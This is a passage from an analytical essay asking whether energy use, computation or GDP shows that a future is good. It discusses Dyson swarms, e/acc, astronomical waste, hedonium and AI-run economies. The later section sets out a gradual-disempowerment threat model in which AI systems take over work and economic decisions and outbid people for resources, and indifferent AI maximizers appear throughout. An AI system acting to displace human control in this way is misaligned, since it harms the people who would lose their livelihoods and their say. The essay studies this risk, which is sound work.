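In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at the University of Oxford, worked out how a civilization might capture most of the Sun's output and use it to send probes to other galaxies. They describe a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around a star, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson. Robots would mine Mercury, launch the material into orbit and make it into collectors, which would power more mining to build more collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed, among other things, that turning mined material into working collectors takes five years and that only a tenth of the available energy goes effectively into lifting it. They estimated that this cycle would take apart the whole planet in about 31 years. The title refers to the launch of the probes, which would need only about six hours of the Sun's output.

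A rough calculation shows that a lack of energy would not delay the final stages. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun emits in less than 80 minutes. If only a tenth of the Sun's energy went into the lifting, it would take about 13 hours.

These estimates depend on masses, distances, efficiencies and construction times, none of which changes if the builder wants paperclips instead of hospitals. Armstrong and Sandberg asked what humanity could do if it wanted to, but a machine with no interest in humanity could follow the same plan on the same timetable. A builder with concerns besides expansion might choose to expand more slowly, so the speed of expansion could be more informative than its final size.

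Their plan depends on automation that nobody has built, and some scientists doubt it would be wise to try. Jason Wright, an astronomer at Penn State University, told Prisco that harnessing all the Sun's power would take more material than the whole asteroid belt contains, and could alter the structure of the solar system and the habitability of Earth. He called it neither realistic nor desirable. Philip Metzger, a planetary physicist who wants to move industry into space, has a similar objection to Type I, saying that using all of a planet's energy would destroy the planet.

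If people still lived on Earth, a good builder would at least leave them their sunlight. The Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ of the Sun's 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, or less than one part in two billion, so a builder who left a gap in the swarm for the Earth would lose almost no energy. K would differ only in the eleventh decimal place between a captured Sun with a living Earth and a captured Sun with a frozen one, a difference far too small for an astronomer to measure.

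Even a slight concern for people could be enough for an AI to leave the Earth its sunlight, which is only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. But the indifferent agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model would take that share if collecting it yielded more resources than it used. Whether the Earth stays lit depends on the agent's goals, which an observer can't infer from the size of the swarm.

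### Searching for waste heat

Astronomers have looked for Dyson swarms around other stars by searching for their waste heat. Computers and factories turn the electricity they use into heat, which a swarm would have to radiate away to avoid melting. A complete swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun would settle at about 390 kelvin (120 °C) if it radiated heat outward from its whole surface. Objects at that temperature glow in the infrared, so a star with a swarm should look dim in visible light and unusually bright in the infrared.

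Prisco describes a 2024 study of five million stars in the Milky Way that found seven candidate Dyson spheres. Wright concluded that such spheres must be extremely rare if they exist at all, and added that the seven may be false positives. Astronomers plan to examine the candidates with the James Webb Space Telescope.

If one of the seven turned out to be real, astronomers could use its brightness and temperature to estimate how much power the builders use and how far their collectors are from the star. They could not tell whether the power supports a trillion contented people or a trillion paperclip machines, because both give off the same heat if they use the same energy. Arbital's traveller is similarly able to tell that someone built the superconducting cables, but not why.

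Dust could also explain the seven candidates, because dust near a star absorbs starlight and radiates it again as infrared. Astronomers have to rule this out before they can claim to have found a swarm. If they can't always tell a civilization from dust by its waste heat, they are much less likely to be able to tell from it whether the civilization is good.

### The case for growth in energy use

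Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement to advance technology, and AI in particular, as fast as possible. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, by two of its pseudonymous founders (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), treats energy use as a measure of a civilization's progress. It describes the growth of energy use, life and intelligence as a single process, and concludes that a civilization that captures more free energy is further along in the only direction life has ever had.

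Effective accelerationists begin with the physicist Jeremy England, who studies how matter behaves when energy flows through it. As they read him, matter rearranges itself to extract energy from its surroundings, and the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy, a measure of disorder. On this view, living things replicate because more replicators use up free energy faster, and evolution is a special case of the same principle. They describe intelligence as a faster form of adaptation that lets living things spot useful patterns and acquire more resources.

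Jezos and bayeslord extend this to societies. They see companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that directs energy to those that help civilization grow. They conclude that people should help this process along instead of slowing it down, which they call following the "will of the universe". They have no particular loyalty to biological life. Some in the movement, including Jezos, call themselves post-humanists and expect that intelligence will have to move into non-biological forms to spread to the stars.

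Part of their case is economic, and someone could accept it while rejecting the thermodynamics. They argue that markets with many competing experiments find good uses for a new technology more reliably than regulators, who have to work with simplified models of a complicated society. In support, they cite a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher, which says roughly that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. But fitness in biology means success at leaving offspring, so the theorem describes how fast another count rises, which doesn't show whether anyone is better off.

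The e/acc argument deserves to be taken seriously because, if it is correct, a high K is a sign of success. If only a civilization rich in life and mind could capture a star's energy, an astronomer who found a Dyson swarm could infer that its builders had such a civilization. The argument holds only if physics favours energy capture in the way e/acc's proponents describe and the captured energy goes to things that matter.

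### What England's physics shows

England's work builds on a result by the physicist Gavin Crooks about processes that release heat. In its simplest form, for a system in contact with surroundings at one temperature, it says:

$$\frac{P(\text{forward})}{P(\text{reverse})}=e^{Q/k_BT}$$

The left-hand side compares the probability that a system goes through a particular detailed sequence of changes with the probability that it goes through the same sequence in reverse. Q is the heat released into the surroundings, T is their temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. A process that releases $10k_BT$ of heat is about 22,000 times as likely to run forwards as backwards. This is why a broken egg doesn't put itself back together.

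The exponential in this equation does favour processes that release heat, but only relative to their own reversals. The equation doesn't compare two different futures, such as a planet covered with solar panels and the same planet covered with forest, so a claim that the universe exponentially favours the panels would need a different theorem.

In 2013 England used this kind of reasoning to find the least entropy that a self-replicating system has to produce each time it copies itself:

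$$\Delta S_{\text{total}}\ge k_B\ln\frac{g}{\delta}$$

Here g is the rate at which the system makes copies, and δ is the rate at which a copy would turn back into its ingredients. A replicator has to produce more entropy if it copies itself faster or if its copies are more durable. This gives e/acc some support, because if two replicators are equally durable, the one that uses up more free energy can grow faster.

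The formula only sets a minimum, though, and a replicator can produce far more entropy than that without growing any faster, just as an idling car burns fuel without moving. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and sometimes that means using less energy. If food is scarce, for example, a strain of bacteria that can make the same number of copies from half as much sugar will usually outcompete the other strain.

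England's later idea of dissipative adaptation is closer to what Jezos and bayeslord have in mind. It describes particles that an outside energy source keeps pushing around. When the particles absorb a burst of energy, rearrange and release the energy as heat, the rearrangement is hard to undo. After many such changes, the particles may end up in arrangements that look well suited to absorbing energy from that source, even without natural selection.

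This is an interesting possibility about how lifelike order might arise, but it does not imply that the arrangement that uses the most energy will always form. The likelihood of an arrangement also depends on how much energy it contains and how easily the particles can reach it. The relevant heat is released as the arrangement forms, so an arrangement can form through a great deal of dissipation and then dissipate very little. Thermodynamics alone also doesn't determine how fast a change happens. A sheet of paper in a library would release free energy if it burned, but it can last for centuries because nothing ignites it.

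The forum post *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* describes the core idea of e/acc as a simple and powerful principle that favours the spread of ever more complex, intelligent and productive life. None of the quantities in the two formulas above measures complexity, intelligence or productivity. People add those concepts when they interpret the physics, and that interpretation is the part of the argument that most needs defending.

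### Useful to whom?

Jezos and bayeslord first describe the favoured direction as matter capturing free energy and converting it to entropy, and later as civilizations capturing free energy and converting it to "utility". These descriptions are very different, but Jezos and bayeslord treat them as equivalent.

Anything that absorbs sunlight and gives it off as heat uses up free energy and produces entropy. A cloud of dark dust would produce entropy at the same rate as a swarm of computers if it blocked as much sunlight at the same distance from the Sun and was just as warm. Nobody thinks that the dust would be a triumph for life, so producing entropy is not a plausible goal, even though physicists can measure it.

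Utility is a more plausible goal, but it is no longer a resource count. The work that free energy can do is, roughly, a force moving something over a distance. A motor that lifts a kilogram by a metre does the same work whether it lifts food or a bomb. People call a motor useful in the everyday sense when it helps someone get what they want. In the formula V = R × q, entropy production belongs with R, whereas utility already includes q. If e/acc is about producing more utility, few people would disagree, but they would still need to know whose utility it is, and they can't find that out by measuring energy.

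The argument also gives no reason why people should want what the universe favours. A reader who commented under the text imagined a doctor who doesn't treat a woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that she die and return her nutrients to the soil. This isn't quite fair to e/acc, since its supporters want more life. They could reply that they don't approve of everything that happens, and that life is worth expanding because it is such a rare and special state of matter. That is a respectable view about the value of life, but it doesn't follow from any theorem about heat. It also gives supporters a reason to count living things instead of joules.

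### Whether consciousness comes with scale

Supporters of e/acc have responded to the worry that a civilization could capture a star's energy yet contain no conscious beings. Jezos and bayeslord suggest that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale. They also say there is no need to worry about "zombie" intelligences, which are capable but not conscious, because they would be at a disadvantage against conscious ones. If so, a high-energy civilization would contain many conscious minds whether or not anyone planned it.

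They present the threshold as a supposition and cite no evidence for it. A system cannot cross it through energy use alone. Sharma notes that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a dim light bulb, and nobody believes that the bulb is conscious. The supposition must therefore be about how a system uses its energy, which K doesn't measure. Perhaps any sufficiently advanced computation is conscious, but that is a separate, unsettled question.

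The two suggestions are also hard to combine. If consciousness always comes with enough intelligence, there will be no highly intelligent zombies for conscious machines to compete with. If such zombies are possible, consciousness will spread only if it helps the machines that have it win. It might help, for example, if conscious minds deal better with unfamiliar problems. But if consciousness uses energy without improving performance, competition would remove it. Competition may also stop, because a single machine that has taken over a solar system has no rivals left.

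Even if both suggestions are true, the reply has a larger gap, because a conscious mind can be miserable. A star-sized civilization of suffering minds would pass every test that e/acc proposes. Pain helps drive animals to find food and avoid injury, so conscious creatures that are good at getting resources are not necessarily happy.

Even if scale guaranteed consciousness, high-energy futures would not necessarily be better on average. Suppose half of them are good, a quarter contain no conscious minds and a quarter contain mostly misery, with values of +1, 0 and −1 for each unit of energy. The average is +0.25. Now suppose that scale fills the empty futures with minds, and that half of these futures turn out happy and half miserable. The share of good futures rises from 50% to 62.5% and the share of miserable ones from 25% to 37.5%, so the average is still +0.25. To argue that guaranteed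 consciousness raises the average, supporters of e/acc would have to show that minds which appear through scale and competition are more often happy than not, and nothing in their text or in England's physics addresses that.

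## Computation: counting operations and possible minds

Computation is a more plausible indicator of value than energy or matter. Energy benefits people only when someone uses it, but if minds can run on computers, then some computation is itself a person's life. The number of operations per second would then show roughly how many people the computers could support.

### From starlight to possible lives

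Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people that might be. He wanted to know what humanity loses by delaying space settlement, since uncollected starlight is wasted. He started with the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that contains the Milky Way, and combined three rough numbers.

| Assumption | Value | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the supercluster | 10¹³ | 10¹³ stars |
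| Operations per second from the resources of one star | 10⁴² | 10⁵⁵ operations per second |
| Operations per second needed to simulate one human brain | 10¹⁷ | 10³⁸ brains at once |

If a life lasts about a century, every century of delay wastes 10³⁸ possible lives or, as Bostrom rounds it, 10²⁹ a second.

The figure of 10⁴² operations comes from a 2002 manuscript by Robert Bradbury. It assumes a planet-sized computer that runs on a star's energy and is built with molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that assemble things atom by atom. Nobody has such machines. The brain figure is at the high end of the usual range, which lowers the estimated number of lives. Bostrom also assumes that simulating a person's surroundings takes little extra computing, and that a simulated brain would have experiences like a human's.

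Sharma bases a lower estimate on present-day hardware, assuming that computers in 2026 perform 10¹² operations per joule and that a brain performs 10¹⁶ operations per second. On those figures, a star like the Sun could power 3.8 × 10²² brain-equivalents, about 260 times fewer than Bostrom's 10²⁵ per star. Sharma warns that the brain figure alone could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, because researchers disagree about which events in a brain count as operations.

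For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, Bostrom gives a second estimate that counts only flesh-and-blood people. If each star supports 10¹⁰ of them, the supercluster has room for 10²³, and every second of delay wastes more than ten trillion possible lives. This smaller estimate still supports his argument, which depends only on the number being huge.

Bostrom presents his estimates as lower bounds on how many lives there could be, because better technology might make room for more people. But for the technology he assumes, 10³⁸ is an upper bound on how many lives there will be, since it requires every operation at every star to go into running human minds. If only a thousandth of the 10⁵⁵ operations per second are used this way, the number falls to 10³⁵, and if none are, it falls to zero, even though the operation count stays the same.

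He also assumes that the lives would be worth living, which he considers a modest assumption. People commonly suppose that most lives today are worthwhile, and a civilization that could settle a supercluster could probably provide at least minimally good conditions. But being able to provide them doesn't mean it would. A paperclip maximizer that had spread through the supercluster could also provide good conditions but would have no reason to do so.

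Bostrom concluded that people who want as many good lives as possible should put safety ahead of speed. If the resources last for billions of years, one percentage point less risk of losing them is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. However, he sometimes equates safety with the probability that colonization eventually happens. By that measure, a paperclip maximizer would count as safe, because it would colonize the supercluster. His definition of existential risk handles this case better, because it includes any outcome that permanently and drastically limits the potential of intelligent life from Earth. Later writers have mostly followed the broader idea. The EA Forum entry *Astronomical waste* notes that they typically use that phrase for the losses from failed or flawed expansion, not for the losses from delay.

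### Computation that nobody experiences

In 2004, and again in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a society he called "a Disneyland with no children". Its economy is extraordinarily productive and it contains structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, but nobody in it is conscious and nobody's welfare matters.

He thought competition could produce such a society in small steps. A digital worker might hand over its tasks one by one to specialized programs that do them more cheaply. Eventually the economy might consist of programs trading with one another, with no minds like a person's left. This could happen without anyone intending it, and operations per second could rise at every step.

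Existing data centres show why it is risky to convert operations into minds. Sharma estimates that the share of the world's data-centre computing suited to AI came to between 100,000 and 10 million brain-equivalents in 2024. But most of this computing was serving video, processing payments and running searches, so the estimate is not a count of minds. Sharma describes the figures as ceilings on physical capacity.

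The main doubt about simulated brains is whether this type of computer can be conscious at all, so the doubt applies to every copy at once. The number of conscious lives would be either 10³⁸ or zero. If the chance that simulated brains are conscious is one in a thousand, the expected number is 10³⁵, which is still enormous and may matter to someone deciding how much to care about the question. But an observer who sees 10⁵⁵ operations per second still can't tell whether the real number is 10³⁸ or zero. To find out, the observer would need a theory of consciousness and a look at the programs.

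### Pleasure and pain per joule

If the computers do run conscious minds, most of those minds may be there to work. In a passage of his 2014 book, reprinted on a blog as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), Bostrom discusses emulations, which are working copies of human brains in software. He asks whether a typical emulated worker would suffer or enjoy working hard. He warns readers not to answer by imagining how they would feel if they had to work constantly and never saw their families again, because the worker might have a very different temperament. If a contented worker and a miserable one do the same task equally well on the same hardware, their employer pays the same amount for computing.

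Some minds might exist only for the sake of what they feel. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman (2012) gave the name "hedonium" to computing hardware optimized to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy, and "dolorium" to hardware optimized to produce the most pain. The EA Forum entry *Hedonium* credits him with introducing the term "hedonium".

Shulman was writing for hedonistic utilitarians, who judge the future by the total of pleasure minus pain. Life on Earth uses a tiny part of the Sun's energy, and animals' nervous systems use only a small part of that. If a civilization spread through the galaxy and used even a modest share of its resources for hedonium or dolorium, these would therefore outweigh all the human and animal feeling on Earth. Minds running on computers built for other tasks would also matter far less. The total is then approximately:

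$$V\approx E_h H-E_d D$$

Here $E_h$ and $E_d$ are the amounts of energy that go into hedonium and dolorium, H is the pleasure hedonium produces per joule, and D is the pain dolorium produces per joule.

Shulman expects by default that H equals D. A feeling may need connections to memory, decisions and conscious reflection to count as pleasure or pain, but the connections needed would be much the same for both. Although the worst pains seem much stronger than the best pleasures, Shulman argues that evolution would produce this pattern whatever the limits of pleasure are. An animal loses far more chances to reproduce by dying than it gains from mating once, so the pain of a deadly injury is stronger than the pleasure of sex. Hedonium's designers would not be trying to keep an animal alive, so they could make pleasure as intense as possible. If H equals D, a future with moderately more hedonium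 than dolorium is good by hedonistic utilitarian standards, and Shulman thinks quite weak benevolence could be enough to produce one.

In the comments, Gwern objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so pleasure might be a rarer, more orderly state that takes more work to create and maintain. He added that pain is easy to cause by stimulating nerves, while pleasure is hard to induce. Shulman answered that evolved animals feel pain when their bodies malfunction, which can happen in many ways, but an artificial mind need not link malfunction to pain. That is a good answer if the mind is cut off from the world. Gwern was thinking of minds whose satisfaction depends on true information about the outside world, and someone has to put the world in order before those minds can be satisfied.

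Knutsson (2017) objects to asking whether pleasure or pain takes fewer resources to produce. He asks readers to imagine the same question about units of fear and pride, called fearons and pridons. Nobody can answer it without knowing what one unit of each is, and he thinks pleasure and pain have the same problem. Philosophers have proposed using the smallest difference in feeling that a subject notices as the unit. But people might reject this measure if a machine produced huge numbers of these differences without seeming to suffer or enjoy itself very much.

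Even with agreed units, efficiency does not measure intensity. As Knutsson points out, the most efficient hardware might produce many mild pleasures instead of a few overwhelming ones. H could therefore equal D even if the worst pain is much more intense than the best pleasure. The comparison also leaves out the cost of designing and building the hardware, and pain machines might be cheaper to build.

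In *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, Ole Martin Moen argues, by contrast, that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension along which experiences vary. That would help with Knutsson's worry about units, but it wouldn't establish that H equals D. Hot and cold are also on a single scale, but warming a room by one degree can take more energy than cooling it by one degree.

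Magnus Vinding objects in *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2022) that Shulman assumes symmetry without defending it. Some philosophers, following Epicurus, hold that the complete absence of pain is the most pleasure anyone can have. If they are right, pleasure has no extreme to match extreme pain. Vinding also thinks suffering could stay intense in a competitive future, because intense suffering seems to have helped animals survive and might also help artificial minds compete.

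Shulman's point about evolution removes one reason to think that D is larger than H, but it doesn't show that they are equal, and he offers equality only as a default. Whether or not they are equal, the number of operations doesn't show whether the outcome is good. Suppose a civilization uses 1,000 units of energy and puts 10 into hedonium and 1 into dolorium. If H and D are both 1, the total is +9. If H is 1 and D is 20, the total is −10. If H and D are both 1 but the civilization swaps the two amounts, the total is −9. The civilization uses the same energy in all three cases and, on equally efficient computers, would perform the same number of operations.

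Shulman's optimism depends on what powerful agents want, not on how much they can compute. Another commenter, Hedonic Treader, argued that producing more hedonium might also lead to more dolorium. If a powerful group wants hedonium, its rivals can extort resources by threatening to make dolorium. If nobody powerful cares about pleasure and pain, there will probably be little of either, since competition favours those who spend their resources on reproducing.

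Vinding's main objection is moral. He denies that any amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, because otherwise it could be right to torture some beings for the pleasure of others. On his view, the absence of happiness isn't a problem if nobody exists who needs it, so creating hedonium adds no value. He also expects a vast future to contain a lot of extreme suffering even if it avoids the worst risks. Someone who accepts these claims should treat a very high operation count as a bad sign, because more computing creates more chances for extreme suffering, which nothing could outweigh.

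### Minds that have nothing but contentment

Hedonium would be an excellent outcome if ethical hedonism is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* defines this as the view that only pleasure has value and only pain or displeasure has disvalue. Many people also want to have real friends, understand something, or finish work they are proud of. A mind that feels constant bliss and does nothing else has none of these, even if it never misses them.

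The search for efficiency would tend to remove things like friendship and understanding. Shulman imagines designers streamlining conscious software until it has only the features that produce the most pleasure on given hardware. Friendship requires memory and at least two minds, and understanding requires something to understand. If a simpler mind feels the same pleasure with fewer operations, a machine that maximizes pleasure will run the simpler mind. A world of hedonium could therefore contain far more minds than a world of full human lives using the same number of operations, and still be much worse to someone who values full lives.

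Bostrom points out that his estimate doesn't depend on hedonism. A life could also go well because of flourishing, meaningful relationships, noble character, individual expression or the appreciation of beauty. As long as a theory adds up the welfare of different people and doesn't give less weight to later lives, 10³⁸ good lives are far better than 10²³. He also allows for values that don't grow in proportion to the number of lives, such as diversity. A billion identical copies of one happy mind are worth a billion times as much as one copy to a hedonist, but hardly more than one copy to someone who cares only about diversity. Bostrom's conclusion still holds if some other important value does grow with the number of lives.

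This is a good argument that a lot is at stake on many theories of welfare, but the theories differ on which computations are worth running. The EA Forum's entry on hedonium also mentions utilitronium, a broader term that can mean matter optimized for whatever is ultimately valuable, such as satisfied preferences, so two people who both want the universe full of utilitronium could want very different programs.

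The table compares four programs that might run on the same computers. The last column is for someone who thinks only suffering makes a world better or worse.

| What the computers run | Hedonism | Broader theories of welfare | Only suffering counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that nobody experiences | Zero | Zero | Zero |
| Varied lives, mostly happy | Good | Very good | Bad, because some people suffer |
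| Hedonium | As good as possible | Anywhere from poor to good | Zero |
| Dolorium | As bad as possible | Terrible | As bad as possible |

Hedonium and programs that nobody experiences score the same in the last column, but the hedonist rates them very differently. Learning how many operations per second the computers perform would lead any of the three only to rate a good world higher or a bad one lower.

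### Computing now or a trillion years from now

An operation count also depends on when someone takes it. The reason is Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. It sets the least energy that a computer has to give off as heat when it erases one bit of information:

$$E\ge k_BT\ln 2$$

T is the temperature of the surroundings that take up the heat. Erasing a bit reduces the number of states the computer's memory might be in, so the memory's entropy falls, and entropy elsewhere has to rise by at least as much. Colder surroundings gain the same entropy from less heat, so erasing a bit takes less energy.

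A computer can avoid most erasures by working reversibly. It keeps all its intermediate results, copies out the answer and then runs every step backwards to restore its memory to its original state. This takes about twice as many operations for the same answer, so the number of operations isn't even a reliable measure of how much a computer has worked out. Reversible computers still have to erase something, because they make errors, and correcting an error means erasing the wrong bit.

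Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, asked what this means for a civilization that wants to compute as much as possible. Radiation left over from the early universe fills space and is now at about 2.7 kelvin. It cools as the universe expands, until it reaches a minimum temperature set by the expansion itself. The table gives the most bits that one joule can erase at several temperatures.

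| Surroundings | Temperature (kelvin) | Erasures per joule |
|---|---|---|
| A warm room | 300 | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Background radiation today | 2.7 | 3.9 × 10²² |
| Background radiation in about 270 billion years | 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10³¹ |
| The final temperature, in about 1.4 trillion years | 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ | 3.9 × 10⁵² |

Once the universe cools from today's background temperature to its final one, a given amount of energy will allow 10³⁰ times as much computation. The mass of the Earth, turned into energy then, would power more computation than the whole observable universe would if it were turned into energy today. Sandberg and colleagues therefore suggest that advanced civilizations might gather resources early and then aestivate, as some animals do when they sleep through a hot summer. Their members could pause themselves, so that a trillion years would pass in an instant for them. This would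 help explain why nobody has seen aliens, a puzzle known as Fermi's paradox.

The full factor of 10³⁰ is hard to reach. Near the final temperature, a civilization the size of a supercluster would have to wait about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from a single erasure. In a version that Sandberg and colleagues call more realistic, the civilization works at 10⁻⁸ kelvin and performs 10⁹³ erasures on 10¹⁰ watts, about the output of a large power station. This would take 5.7 × 10⁴⁴ years, so it is possible only if matter doesn't decay first. On the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by power, 10¹⁰ watts gives a K of 0.4, well below present-day humanity's 0.73, and the civilization would score even lower while it slept. A ranking by operations per second would also put it behind humanity during its sleep, but far ahead once it woke and began performing more than 10⁴⁰ erasures a second.

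If the aestivation hypothesis is right, a civilization with a low count can still have an enormous future, though not necessarily a good one. An agent that wants to run happy lives has a reason to wait for colder surroundings, but so does one that wants dolorium or more digits of pi. An agent that cares about people alive today has some reason to start sooner, because not all of them can wait. But it could look after them now with a small part of its resources and save the rest.

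### The objection that waiting gains nothing

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, accept Landauer's principle but reject the conclusion. They say Sandberg and colleagues implicitly assume a computer has to dump its entropy into the background radiation. It can instead transfer the entropy to the many other things in the universe that have room for it.

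How much room a system has is its negentropy, the gap between its present entropy and the most it could have with the same energy. For example, a hot rock and a cold rock have negentropy as long as their temperatures differ. An ideal engine can let heat flow from the hot rock to the cold one, use the work to erase bits and push the bits' entropy into the cold rock. This can go on until the rocks reach the same temperature. The number of erasures depends only on how much entropy the two rocks could still take in:

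$$N=\frac{S_{\max}-S}{k_B\ln 2}$$

This formula doesn't include the temperature of the background radiation, so one bit of negentropy erases one bit of error whether the civilization uses it today or in a trillion years.

Bennett and colleagues find that waiting pays only after a civilization has taken control of all the matter it can reach and has used up every difference within it. By then everything it owns is at one temperature, and the only thing left to exploit is the gap between that temperature and the background. They compare a greedy civilization, which uses the gap as soon as it appears, with a patient one. For matter with a constant heat capacity C, a temperature $T_R$ and a background at temperature T, the number of erasures is:

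$$N=\frac{C}{k_B\ln 2}\left(\frac{T_R}{T}-1-\ln\frac{T_R}{T}\right)$$

The bracket is about 0.31 if the civilization uses the matter when it is twice as warm as the background, and about 6.7 if it waits until the matter is ten times as warm, so waiting yields nearly 22 times as many erasures. The greedy civilization can't catch up later, because its matter has already cooled to the background temperature, and it gains almost nothing by using each further small drop in that temperature as it comes.

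A civilization that doesn't yet control all the matter within reach has an alternative to waiting, even if everything it already owns is at one temperature. It can build a large insulated box, trap some background radiation inside and put entropy there. Waiting becomes worthwhile only when there is no more matter to build boxes with. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling of the universe is an additional reason to take control of as much of it as possible, including parts that are otherwise useless. This is another case of instrumental convergence, and they note that it isn't specific to computation. It applies equally to a civilization that wants to arrange matter in particular ways, whether as art on the scale of a galaxy, which is their example, or as paperclips.

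The objection looks right about the present universe, where stars and cold space are very far from equilibrium. Its conclusions about the far future are less secure, and Bennett and colleagues say that a more realistic model of the cosmos might change them. If the objection is right, a civilization doesn't have to stay dormant now to compute a lot later, so a low count is less likely to mean that it is saving resources for something great. But a limited stock of negentropy still caps the total number of erasures it can perform. Computing at a high rate today uses up that stock sooner, and whatever is used on something worthless can't be recovered.

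Like Omohundro and Bostrom, Sandberg and colleagues assume that almost any goal requires resources, and they give happiness and knowledge as examples. They then take the amount of information a civilization can process and store as a measure of its potential to create value. This measures only potential, because the value created depends on how the computation is used. If each operation in a simulated brain requires one erasure, 10⁹³ erasures would be enough for about 3 × 10⁶⁶ human lives of a hundred years each, but they could also be used for an extremely long calculation of pi. Sandberg and colleagues also mention a civilization that wants only to reduce suffering and meets another that plans to maintain a lot of it. The first would have a reason to destroy as much of the second's resources as it could, even if this reduced its own future computing.

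Physics limits how much information a kilogram of matter can store and process. They also ask whether it limits how much value a kilogram could embody, a question about what they call the physics of value. An answer would help estimate what is at stake, because any such limit would cap q in V = R × q. But the cap would only describe the best that anyone could do with the kilogram, and its owner might do something else.

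## Economic output: growth in an economy run by AIs

Economic output is arguably a better indicator of a good outcome than joules or operations, because economists measure it in prices. Someone has to want a haircut enough to pay for it, so output seems to include some of the q in V = R × q, where q is the good that each unit of resources does. This works as long as the buyers are people or are buying on people's behalf.

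The usual measure is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of all the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. It is the sum of four kinds of spending:

$$\text{GDP}=C+I+G+(X-M)$$

C is household consumption. I is investment in buildings, machines, software, research and new homes. G is government spending on goods and services, including teachers' salaries but not pensions. X is exports and M is imports, which statisticians subtract because other countries produced them. Hannah Rubinton, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gave the magazine ColoradoBiz the example of a shop that buys a Chinese sofa for $500 and sells it for $1,000. US GDP mostly includes only the $500 difference.

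"Final" means statisticians leave out whatever companies use up in making something else, such as the flour in a loaf of bread. A machine lasts for years, so they count it in full as investment, whatever it makes. "Gross" means they don't subtract the wear on older machines.

GDP leaves out unpaid work, leisure and most damage to nature. It also doesn't depend on how output is divided among people, although some economists adjust it for distribution. And it doesn't separate purchases that do people good from those that don't. If an AI that runs a company buys chips to design better chips, the purchase counts as investment whether or not it benefits anyone.

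GDP could therefore grow tenfold while people consume less. The figures in this table are illustrative. They use constant prices and start from an economy roughly like that of the US today.

| | Year 0 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household consumption | 70 | 62 | 55 |
| Investment that serves people | 15 | 12 | 10 |
| Investment in machines that serve other machines | 3 | 53 | 920 |
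| Government spending | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Exports minus imports | −3 | −2 | 0 |
| **GDP** | **100** | **140** | **1,000** |

Consumption falls by 21% over the twenty years. For GDP to rise tenfold anyway, investment in machines that serve other machines has to grow by about 33% a year. That investment starts out so small that its growth would be hard to notice in the first decade, when GDP grows by 3.4% a year, a good but unremarkable rate for a rich country. In the second decade, GDP grows by about 22% a year.

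Subtracting wear and tear would make the last column less impressive. If 800 of the 920 units only replaced worn-out machines, net output would be 200. That would still be about twice what it was at the start, while people consumed less.

The table's oddest feature is that somebody keeps paying for all the machines. Today a company usually builds a factory because it expects to sell the products to people, or to other companies that sell to people.

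### Why economies have produced what people want

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. About 60% of GDP is paid to workers, a fraction economists call the labour share. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) uses these two figures to explain why economies have mostly served people without anyone planning it. Someone who wants coffee can buy it because farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and they spend that money on things they want. Companies need people as customers and workers, so an economy that stopped meeting basic human needs would break down.

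Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. AI may be able to do the other work too. If AI labour is cheaper for companies than human labour, wages stop being households' main source of income, and households have less to spend. Managers may also leave decisions about investment, hiring and suppliers to AIs, so people would have less say over the economic activity that remains.

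Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to replace workers with AI even if their managers have doubts. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to a faster one. An AI system can be copied for the price of the computing it uses, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers pay taxes on human labour and must follow safety rules, and few such costs apply to AI. People who expect machines to take over an occupation also have less reason to train for it, which makes the machines compare even better with the remaining workers.

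Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two results. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but control a shrinking part of the economy. For example, if household consumption in the table doubled to 140 while GDP rose to 1,000, people would live better, but their share of spending would fall from 70% to 14%. Eventually almost all activity might consist of building computers and running calculations that mean nothing to anyone. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an enormous loss of human potential, even if nobody's living standard falls. Someone who cares only about the comfort of people alive today might call it a good outcome.

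In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy's measured output is very high. AIs might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or companies might stop maintaining supply chains that only people need. Entertainment, including unlimited virtual worlds, and drugs that make people feel good could still be cheap, even for people who don't have enough to eat.

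GDP could grow quickly in either case, and rising wages would not show which case holds. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from earlier work, wages grow as automation begins, because people are still essential for the remaining tasks, and then collapse before automation is complete. Their argument rests on incentives and historical comparisons, and nobody has measured how far the process would go. But it explains how the table's machine investment could find buyers, since companies run by AIs could buy from one another and reinvest what they earn.

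### Misleading measures and competition

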